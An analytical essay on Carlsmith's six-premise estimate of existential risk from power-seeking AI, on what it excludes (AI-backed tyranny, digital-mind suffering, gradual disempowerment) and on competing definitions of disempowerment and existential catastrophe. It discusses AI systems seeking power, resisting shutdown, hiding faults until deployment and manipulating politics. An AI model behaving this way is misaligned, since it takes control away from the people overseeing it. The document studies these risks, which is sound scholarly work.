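# Bad long-term outcomes that do not count as human disempowerment

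## The six-premise argument and the outcomes it leaves out

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but people could also survive such a catastrophe with no way to reach a better future. Much of the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one concerns a single outcome, in which AI systems that humans no longer control take power and keep it. This outcome is usually called human disempowerment, meaning that nearly all humans permanently lose power over their future.

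The long-term future could also go very badly with humans still in charge. A government might use obedient AI systems to make a tyranny permanent, or an economy might come to depend on suffering. Civilisation might also settle into a tolerable state with only a small fraction of the value it could have had. An estimate of the chance of an AI takeover leaves out these outcomes, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a terrible future.

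The estimate discussed here comes from a premise chain, an argument split into steps. Each step gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying these gives the probability of the conclusion. Carlsmith (2021) built a chain of six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The argument is that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek it. The system would also have a reason to resist people who tried to stop it, whereas a melted-down nuclear plant does enormous damage but does not work against the clean-up crew.

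### The six premises

All six premises are about what happens by 2070. Carlsmith chose that date to remind readers that they or their children should live to see the outcome.

The first premise is that it will become possible and financially feasible to build what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. "Advanced" means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. "Strategically aware" means that the model can represent the effects of getting more computing power or preventing a shutdown roughly as well as a person could. AlphaGo plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, since its model covers only the game of Go. Carlsmith deliberately chose a definition that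 doesn't require human-level ability at every task. He gave the premise a 65% probability.

Carlsmith assigns 80% probability to premise 2, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. He uses "incentives" broadly. If customers want tables and the only affordable wood is flammable, he would say there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though nobody wants tables that burn. Similarly, developers might end up with planning, strategically aware systems because the cheapest training methods produce them. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the chance that collections of specialised tools could do the valuable work instead.

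The third premise relies on the term "misaligned", which Carlsmith applies to behaviour that designers did not intend and that is caused by the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since its objective was still the one its designers intended. Some misaligned behaviour does not threaten the species. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers meant it to supply town B as well. That could hurt many people in town B, but the system is not breaking into other computers or fighting off the engineers who want to replace it.

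Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system's active effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, due to problems with its objectives. Carlsmith shortens "power-seeking" to PS and defines two standards of safety. A *fully PS-aligned* system would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, while a *practically PS-aligned* system does not do so on any input it will actually receive. The practical standard is easier to meet, and it depends partly on the system's environment. For example, a system that would seize a data centre if it received a certain message can still meet this standard if it never receives that message.

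Premise 3 is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than to build ones that are not but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. He expected full PS-alignment to be very hard, but was much less sure that practical PS-alignment would be, because monitoring, limits on a system's capabilities and heavy training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He was also unsure how often a system would manage to hide its faults until after deployment.

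Premise 4 is that some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways. As a threshold for high impact, Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of total damage in 2021 dollars, or about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina. Premise 5 is that some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith assigns 65% to premise 4 and 40% to premise 5. The second number is lower because even a very expensive disaster falls far short of permanent disempowerment, and people would have many chances to react along the way.

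The last premise is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 95% and said he had not thought about it very much. The remaining 5% has to cover possibilities such as the victorious AI systems having good values or leading happy lives.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
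| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practical PS-alignment much harder than attractive misalignment | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact misaligned power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% but attached little weight to the exact figure. With low guesses for every premise, the product was about 1%, and with high guesses it was about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day. Splitting an argument into many premises is also known to bias the result downward, because people hesitate to put any one premise near 100%, and each extra premise then lowers the product. As a check, Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three premises, at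 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### What became of the number

The 5% estimate is one researcher's opinion from April 2021, in a document that uses GPT-3 as its standard example of a language model. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new credences for the separate premises.

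The higher figure appears again in Carlsmith's 2023 post *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which quotes the conclusion of a version less than half as long. There, "greater than 10%" is the probability of a slightly different event: that Carlsmith lives to see AI systems permanently and involuntarily disempower the human species, with no separate adjustment for the possibility that this might turn out well. The difference is small at 95% for premise 6, but it would be larger for anyone less sure of that premise.

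The shorter version was written for Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection on the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Thorstad, one of its editors, has since criticized the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) takes the six premises from the 2025 chapter, still with the 2070 date, and challenges the support for premises 3 and 4. Thorstad grants that power would help an agent reach most goals, but argues that this does not mean most agents would pursue power whatever they had to sacrifice for it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his aims, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To reach premise 5, a defender has to show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept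 the ruin of humanity to gain power, and Thorstad finds no argument that shows this.

As part of his evidence, Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer in a chat may be a poor guide to what a much more capable agent would do with real power in reach. Still, the demand for a stronger argument is fair. If Thorstad is right, the credences on premises 3 and 4 should fall, which would lower the product. That would not be a reason to lower the chance of a permanent human tyranny, which does not require an AI system with goals of its own.

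### Where other bad futures drop out

Call the event in premises 1 to 5 *D*, for disempowerment by misaligned AI, and call an existential catastrophe *C*. The premise chain yields

P(D) × P(C | D) = P(C and D),

which is the chance that both happen. The full chance of an existential catastrophe is larger:

P(C) = P(C and D) + P(C and not D).

None of the six premises bears on the second term. On the 2021 credences, *D* had a probability of 5.4%, and the other 94.6% covered futures in which at least one of the first five premises is false. Many of those futures may be fine, but the argument includes no estimate of how many are not.

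Premise 6 is the only premise about value, but it applies only to futures that satisfy the first five, so it cannot add bad outcomes in which misaligned AI never took over. Setting its probability to 100% would raise the 2021 product only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Readers who think that some AI takeovers would turn out well would lower that probability, which removes those cases from the total.

The definitions exclude most of these outcomes earlier in the argument. Premises 3 and 4 concern power-seeking that designers did not intend and that comes from an AI system's own objectives. A system that gathers power or does something monstrous because its owner told it to is working as designed, so these premises don't cover it. Premise 5 requires that nearly everyone lose power permanently, which also excludes a future in which humans stay in control and use that control terribly.

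The word "unintended" also excludes deliberate handovers of power to AI systems, even ones that later generations would regret. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should hold power forever, and thinks that sharing it with AI systems may eventually be right if people choose to do so knowingly. A less clear case is one where developers believe that a system is likely to seize power and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts that as unintended, but concedes that this classification is not especially principled.

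Carlsmith wrote that an estimate from these premises is a lower bound, even for the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it did not look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Systems too limited to count as APS might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like these.

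That small addition excludes catastrophes in which misaligned power-seeking is not central. In a footnote to the final calculation, Carlsmith sets aside scenarios in which AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways and scenarios in which misalignment leads to existential catastrophe without power-seeking. He does not estimate the probability of either.

He chose this narrow scope deliberately, describing his subject at the start as "a very specific type of worry" and saying that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophe. His reason is that a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not fight to keep that power when people move to switch it off. People should then have a good chance of noticing the problem and fixing it before it grows to an existential scale. This is a reasonable case for thinking that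 power-seeking is the most likely way for an *unintended* AI failure to become permanent. It is much weaker where the harm is intended, or where nobody regards it as harm, because then the people who could switch the system off do not want to.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report frames the problem as avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this framing pushes estimates of the risk too low. Whether or not it does, a world can escape misaligned AI in 2070 and still be far from safe.

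### Three futures outside the count

Suppose that by the 2060s companies run most of the economy on trillions of digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and may be able to feel. These minds do as they are told and never try to escape, so they are practically PS-aligned. The cheapest way to train them involves something very like pain, repeated in every copy. Their owners either do not know this or do not ask, and the humans who live on the proceeds are comfortable and free. This is a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. Practical PS-alignment concerns how a system behaves, so a system can be practically PS-aligned and still suffer. Carlsmith warned that careless efforts to use, contain and train AI systems could do serious harm if those systems matter morally, and that people have very little idea how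 to tell which ones do. This was not his topic, though, and none of the six credences reflects it.

In the next story, AI systems work faithfully for their owners, poverty and most diseases are gone, and there are no victims of that kind. But states and firms still compete, and each gradually gives up whatever slows it down, first leisure, then beauty, then any serious attempt to work out what all the growth is for. Life remains tolerable, and is rich by the standards of 2026, but it is far below the best feasible future, the best that civilisation could realistically have reached. By the time anyone minds, the arrangement is too entrenched to change. Carlsmith raised this kind of worry in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, arguing that competition could wear away good things even after engineers had solved the technical problem of alignment. Some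 of these races leave every competitor worse off, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. A rival that wants only to grow and consume is harder to deal with, because the waste is its goal and no bargain would tempt it.

Losses like this can last. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues more generally that events other than existential catastrophes can have effects on astronomical timescales, and that the coming century might lock in values, institutions and distributions of power, making them extremely hard to change for a very long time.

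In the last story, the head of a large state puts AI systems in charge of the police, the army and the tax office. The ruler no longer has to rely, as earlier autocrats did, on soldiers and officials who might refuse or obstruct orders, and the systems will go on enforcing the ruler's instructions after the ruler dies. They never seek any power that the ruler did not mean them to have. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human actors, while noting that this does not make them innocuous. In a later post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he lists misuse by power-seeking humans among the long-term risks from AI other than misalignment. Nearly everyone on Earth has permanently lost any say over the future, but this outcome adds nothing to the 5% because the power went to a person who meant to have it.

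## What counts as human disempowerment

The dictator with obedient AI systems leaves nearly everyone powerless, yet a human still directs the future. Whether this is human disempowerment depends on what the phrase means, which people who argue about AI risk have often left vague. In an online discussion of *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI*, the author agreed with a critic that the paper could have explained the notion more clearly. Thorstad mentions the ambiguity as one way to attack premise 5. A critic could separate the possible kinds of disempowerment, then ask whether the worst of them will happen.

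### Three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) starts from two concepts of power that philosophers already use. One person has *power over* another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself.

Power over someone can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over people *domination*. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though one likely factor is whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. Some philosophers hold that a person who could control others at will already dominates them, even without ever doing so. Bales thinks very powerful AI systems would probably dominate humans in that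 potential sense, so he concentrates on active domination, in which the holder uses the power. From here on, "domination" means active domination.

*Incapacitation* is a loss of "power to", by which Bales means the capacity to build a flourishing life, including getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something worth doing. Humanity as a species suffers *disenfranchisement* to the extent that humans lack influence over how civilisation develops, which is a wider meaning than losing the vote.

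Incapacitation, domination and disenfranchisement can each happen without the others. An AI system might take all the world's land and energy without giving anyone an order. People would starve, but nobody would be controlling what they did, so this is incapacitation without domination. Another system might force people to work on some limited project without trying to influence where civilisation goes afterwards. It would dominate its workers without disenfranchising humanity. Bales also describes a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. These people can run their own lives, but they have no say in the vast majority of what happens.

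Confusing these senses of "power" can make a weak argument look strong. One such argument is that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. Bales concludes that this argument is invalid because it changes the meaning of "power" halfway through. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal, which is a claim about "power to". But only domination always requires someone else to lose power. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, and the patients can do more as well.

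Bales then looks for better arguments. To disempower people by ruling them, AI systems must be strong enough to control humans but still have some use for human labour or some reason to fear human resistance. Bales calls this range of abilities the Goldilocks zone and is not sure it exists. Force would probably also have to work better than trade, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from humans allied with other AI systems. AI systems could ruin people by seizing resources even if there is no Goldilocks zone. But that would probably require goals so large in scale that the systems never had enough resources, and Bales considers the existing case for expecting such goals speculative. He concludes that the question of radical disempowerment remains unsettled.

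### The sense that premise 5 needs

Carlsmith's discussion of premise 5 fits disenfranchisement best, though he does not divide disempowerment up in this way. One AI system might come to rule the world, or many might compete for it. In both cases, he thinks the key question is whether humans have been left out. He compares the human position with that of chimpanzees, who have little power relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. The comparison also applies to chimpanzees who never meet a human. They may live much as their ancestors did, but they have no influence over whether humans cut down their forest.

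Premise 5 requires AI systems to cause a lasting and nearly complete disenfranchisement of humanity by seeking power in ways that nobody intended. Domination is not necessary, since people could lose all influence over the future without anyone ordering them about. Neither domination nor incapacitation would be enough. If an AI system enslaved humanity for ten years and then lost a war, the result would be terrible, but the disempowerment would not be permanent. A famine caused by AI systems could kill billions and still leave the survivors in charge.

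For Bales, humanity is disenfranchised only if no process that gives people a central part steers civilisation, and he counts both democratic consultation and "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as such processes. Oddly, this means that humanity is not disenfranchised if one human dictator shapes civilisation, even if nearly everyone alive is dominated and many are also incapacitated, because the species still has its influence through that one person.

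Bales acknowledges early on that a group of humans might use AI to seize power and so disempower everyone else, but says that his paper is about a different danger. His definition requires little for humanity to count as empowered, which matters if it is used for a wider purpose. In a footnote, he adds that if humans went extinct but left a plan for AI systems to carry out, humanity would, in a sense, still be directing civilisation. By the same reasoning, humanity would not count as disempowered for as long as AI systems kept enforcing a dead ruler's orders.

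The claim that "nearly all humans" are disempowered can mean that nearly every individual loses power, or that humans lose it as a group. Both are true after an AI takeover, so writers on takeover rarely have to choose. Under a human dictator, nearly every individual loses power but humans as a group do not. Carlsmith describes the key risk as one in which nearly all humans are "permanently and collectively" disempowered, which suggests that he meant the group. His premises would exclude the dictator on either reading, because the power does not go to AI systems that seek it for themselves.

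### Formal and effective control

British monarchs still have to approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. They have formal control over legislation (the rules give them authority over it) but not effective control (the ability to change what happens). The monarchy lost effective control over centuries but kept most of its ceremonies.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority, but have permanently lost any real influence over the direction of civilisation. It scores effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Disempowerment is permanent only if the score is low and people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Ordinary delegation therefore does not count. Governments let central banks set interest rates, for example, but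 they can still change a bank's instructions or abolish it.

A single score also leaves out how influence is divided among people, so a dictatorship and a democracy could both score close to 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges this, and also that deciding which kinds of influence matter requires a value judgement. The word "control" covers both whether humans have any effective influence and which humans have it, and the scale is useful mainly for separating these two questions.

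### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of how people could keep formal control but lose effective control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human needs fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without human work and thought. If AI can do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, economies, cultures and states will no longer depend on people.

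Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want, which gives firms a reason to produce them. As AI systems take over the work, less income goes to labour, and firms produce what those with money want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, and the growth can hide their loss of influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer afford what they need to live.

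Culture has so far depended on people to create it and pass it on, so a set of beliefs that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would not usually last long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that disagrees with much of the argument about gradual disempowerment, calls this a great point. Once human labour is obsolete, cultures will no longer have to keep people productive, and therefore alive, to survive. AI systems that write stories, make music and keep people company might then promote ideas that spread for reasons unrelated to whether they are good for anyone.

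States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so citizens can put pressure on a government by withholding their money or labor. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms and its security from automated police has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a general strike would not stop it from working. Elections might continue, but the laws might be too complicated for any legislator to understand.

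*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a paper that favours taxing the use of AI, compares this with "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of its three examples, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. But those two countries illustrate relative disempowerment better than a poor country would, because their citizens are well provided for and have little say in government. Governments would have to pass the proposed tax while they still had a reason to care about the people it protects.

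Losses in one area worsen losses in the others, since money buys political influence and governments shape both markets and culture. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) suggests why governments might not step in. In its scenario, set around 2049, officials focus on industries that are visibly collapsing and never treat the slow loss of people's economic role as urgent enough to address. Democratic procedures survive, but the public can no longer understand the decisions. The scenario is speculative, and no measurements support its timescale of about thirty years.

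This account does not require any AI system to seek power. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because its rivals have done so, and a ministry automates its benefits office to save money. Each system may do exactly what its owner asked. Humans lose influence because they can no longer compete in the roles that gave it to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could continue until the loss is irreversible.

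For the same reason, premises 4 and 5 do not cover it. The outcome may match premise 5, in which nearly all humans permanently lose power, but that premise requires misaligned power-seeking as the cause. A case can still count if AI systems gain power peacefully. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might do so mainly by selling valuable goods and services. Two histories could therefore look the same to the people living through them, but only the one in which the AI systems had objectives their designers never intended would count towards the estimate.

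### Is it a danger in its own right?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in power. It treats gradual disempowerment as a helpful way to think about competitive pressure, but not as an existential threat in itself. It reasons that if AI systems were truly loyal to their users, people could ask them where a policy was leading, and would choose another policy if they learned that this one would end with humans losing all influence.

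Carlsmith took a similar position in a 2021 footnote. The researcher Andrew Critch had argued that alignment work should focus on settings with many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith disagreed, and wrote that he would feel substantially better if people could align AI systems with the intentions of a single designer or group.

Good advice may not be enough, though. Two states in an arms race could both know that automating their armies will eventually leave their citizens powerless, and each might still go ahead because it expects the other to. Loyal AI advisers might help them find an agreement that both could enforce, or might make each side better at threatening the other. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. A loyal adviser is also of limited use to someone who has lost their income and has nothing left to bargain with.

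Even if the sceptical reply is right and gradual disempowerment adds no new category of risk, the six premises leave much of it out. They cover the versions in which misaligned AI systems seek power, but not those that end in rule by a few humans. The reply therefore matters more for classifying the danger than for deciding whether the 5% estimate includes it.

*Why Do We Need Social Singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, take for granted that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. This assumption needs an argument, because AI development depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, and mass unemployment or political breakdown could disrupt all of them. Such a disruption might give people time to recover their position, but it might also do great damage of its own.

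Direct evidence is scarce so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real-life use of language models and suggests a possible early stage in a society's loss of control. Workers will probably compete with colleagues who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those human-AI teams produce work that expresses different values from the work people would do alone, and they win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it. This is plausible, but patterns in individual conversations cannot show that a whole society is losing control.

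### Six cases

The table applies the three senses to six possible futures, assuming each future is permanent. Premise 4 concerns misaligned power-seeking, and premise 5 concerns the permanent disempowerment that results from it.

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Premise 4 | Premise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | Likely, unless the AI systems simply ignore people or kill them | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
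| Dictator with obedient AI | Yes | Depends on the ruler | No | No | No |
| Democracy that fixes a mistaken moral code | Perhaps, of dissenters and later generations | Only if the code prevents good lives | No | No | No |
| Voters whose preferences AI has shaped | Yes, if the influence is illegitimate | Not necessarily | No, in the strict sense | Only if AI systems did it to gain or keep power that nobody meant them to have | Only if premise 4 holds and voters cannot regain real influence |
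| Willing, informed handover to AI | No, at least at first | Not necessarily | Yes | No | No |
| Comfortable humans with a tiny share of resources | Not necessarily | No | Largely | Only if misaligned AI systems took the rest | Unclear even then |

The democracy is harder to classify than it looks from its row. If most voters sincerely decide that digital minds have no moral standing, and make that rule impossible to repeal, humanity is not disenfranchised, because humans chose the rule. But people born a century later have no influence over it, and some of them may think it monstrous. As with the dead ruler, the definition is satisfied because it does not require the humans with influence to be alive.

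Bales says in a footnote that AI systems which steer civilisation by shaping human preferences and beliefs do not disenfranchise anyone, although he thinks this raises similar issues. This strict reading is defensible, since people still make the decisions. It is less convincing when people have formal control but not effective control. If an AI system can reliably produce any majority it aims for, voters do not control the result even though their votes are genuine. The exact threshold is hard to identify, because parents, teachers and advertisers shape preferences too. A reasonable test is whether people could find out about the influence and undo it if they wanted to.

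Whether the six-premise argument covers these voters depends on why the AI systems influenced them. Carlsmith lists manipulating politics and public debate among the ways a misaligned system might seek power. Premise 4 would therefore cover a system that changed people's opinions to protect its own position. It would not cover a system that changed them as a side effect of holding their attention, since that system was not seeking power. It also would not cover one that a political party used to win elections, because it would be doing what its owners wanted.

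A handover falls outside premises 4 and 5 only if people really choose it, and Carlsmith's standard for such a choice, "full knowledge of what we were doing and why", is demanding. In gradual disempowerment, people may agree to every step without agreeing to the outcome or even foreseeing it. Calling that an informed handover would be misleading, but no AI system forced the outcome on them.

The least settled case is one in which AI systems leave people a small but pleasant corner of the universe. Bales suggests this might happen because the systems care a little about human welfare, or because humans have weapons so destructive that taking the Earth isn't worth the risk. He leaves open whether this is disempowerment, since people can still build a flourishing society, and thinks the word fits better the worse the loss is. He adds that if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered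 humans, then once they existed, their larger share of influence might be just, though that would not make it wise to create them.

Carlsmith briefly considers a similar case in which people cannot remove misaligned AI systems and agree to share power with them. Humans would not have lost power entirely, so premise 5 might be false. He doubts that this arrangement would last, because systems that had seized some power would have reasons to seek more. If the AI systems were obedient and humanity's share of power shrank through ordinary competition, premise 4 would be false as well, however small that share became.

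## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Premise 6 moves the six-premise argument from power to value. Carlsmith, loosely following Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take, but he invites readers to substitute a definition they prefer. The definition they choose can change which outcomes count. A permanent tyranny run with obedient AI counts on nearly every definition except one limited to extinction, even though premise 5 is false in that case. There is more disagreement about tyrannies that might end and comfortable futures that could have been far better.

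*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) sorts the definitions into four families, according to what the catastrophe destroys: humanity itself, the value the future would actually have had, the future's expected value, or humanity's potential. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The same invented numbers can illustrate all four families: the best feasible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and today's expected value is 10.

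### Premature extinction

Extinction is the simplest of these ideas, but it still needs qualifying. The universe will eventually become uninhabitable, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. It is not necessarily a loss if a species evolves into another or gives way to beings that are equally intelligent and sentient. Nor does it matter if the survivors live on another planet. Greaves therefore refines the idea to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Ord uses "humanity" in a similarly broad sense. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as saying that he does not mean the word to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

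The repaired definition is still too narrow because it counts only extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the repaired definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the regime's takeover did most of the damage. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example closer to premise 5, in which a misaligned AI system takes control and makes the future nearly worthless but conserves humans as humans conserve giant pandas.

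Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the phrase "extinction risk" whenever a writer means extinction. More people understand it, and it leaves less to argue about.

### Loss of potential

The most cited definition is probably from Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". An existential catastrophe is what happens if such a risk comes true.

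Bostrom uses technological maturity to distinguish four classes of existential catastrophe. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An asteroid impact kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable global regime blocks new technology |
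| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich economy that nobody is there to enjoy |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | A hostile alien civilisation attacks |

"Dismally" means that only a small part of the achievable value can now be realized, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this. Most of the outcomes that the six premises omit would be flawed realizations. This class includes both an economy built on suffering digital minds and an economy with no minds at all. Bostrom mentions in a note that one could extend his scale of severity to "hellish" states, worse than death, but he does not explore them.

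Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and does not list extinction separately because extinction destroys that potential too. He describes the loss as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which may be extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to these terms by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that the threshold is deliberately vague, but that a catastrophe only counts if very little potential remains. A catastrophe can still be existential if there is a remote chance of recovery.

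Ord's definition is still used in work on AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses it to distinguish the most severe kind of loss of control, in which no later action could bring about a recovery. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than Ord's, because a loss of control with even a tiny chance of recovery would not meet it.

### Which futures are still open

Ord chose not to specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. The simplest answer is that potential is the value of the best future still available. Greaves tests this with a case called *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen. Yet this is the sort of takeover that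 people who worry about existential catastrophe want to prevent. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity.

Carlsmith raises much the same problem in a footnote. If a future can be open however unlikely it is, then wonderful futures are open to a totalitarian regime, or to AI systems that have seized power, because either could choose such a future if it wanted to. In the same sense, jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith, even though he won't do it.

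One reply is to count only realistic futures, as Carlsmith's definition does, but this requires a cut-off for how likely a future must be. The regime has closed off every escape if the cut-off is 5%, but not if it is 0.5%. Greaves concludes that the definition itself should include probabilities.

Ord also considered defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. But the best policy for a world under a dictator includes the dictator stepping down, so by this measure the takeover reduces potential very little. Greaves rejects this definition, arguing that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects the people in charge to act well.

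She suggests that "potential", properly understood, is expected value. Her objections to the other two readings are strong, but they don't require us to adopt this one. A person may sensibly want to know how far the world will fall short of the best it could feasibly do, and expected value does not measure that.

### Actual value and expected value

A definition could also depend only on what actually happens. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could be sure beforehand, or even soon afterwards, whether an event was one. In the escape-hatch case, the takeover is about 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe, but if the rebels win, it never was one. This uncertainty is tolerable because people can still estimate the risk and try to reduce it.

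A stranger consequence is that a trivial act can count as an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across the road may slightly change when people meet and which children they have. If one of those children founded a permanent tyranny a century later, the helpful act would have caused an enormous loss and would therefore qualify. Greaves finds this a little strange but possibly harmless, since refusing to help could just as easily have led to a tyrant and nobody could have known which. Requiring the harm to be part of the event itself, as the deaths are part of a tsunami, would exclude such acts. But it would also exclude a totalitarian takeover, because most of the harm comes in the ages that follow.

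Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world. Suppose the regime with the escape hatch is worth nothing while it lasts, and its overthrow would restore the old expectation of 10. With a 1% chance of overthrow, the takeover reduces the expected value from 10 to 0.1, a loss of 99%. If the rebels later lose their last chance, the expected value falls to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe. If the rebels win, it rises to 10. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential *eucatastrophe*, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

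They think Bostrom's wording is unclear about cases like this. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but if humanity escapes, the destruction of its potential was not permanent.

Greaves makes the expected-value definition more exact. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × (E(V) − E_X(V)).

E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand. E_C(V) is its expected value if *C* happens, and E_X(V) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. To count as an existential catastrophe, *C* must reduce expected value by more than a fraction α of the reduction that such an extinction would cause. Greaves suggests setting α at 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable.

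The formula uses only differences in value, so nobody has to decide which futures have a value of zero. It also leaves out value that does not depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens whom no human ever meets. With the invented numbers, extinction reduces expected value by 10. An event that leaves an expected value of 3 reduces it by 7, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. The takeover with the escape hatch reduces it by 9.9 and counts at either threshold.

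### Secret lock-in

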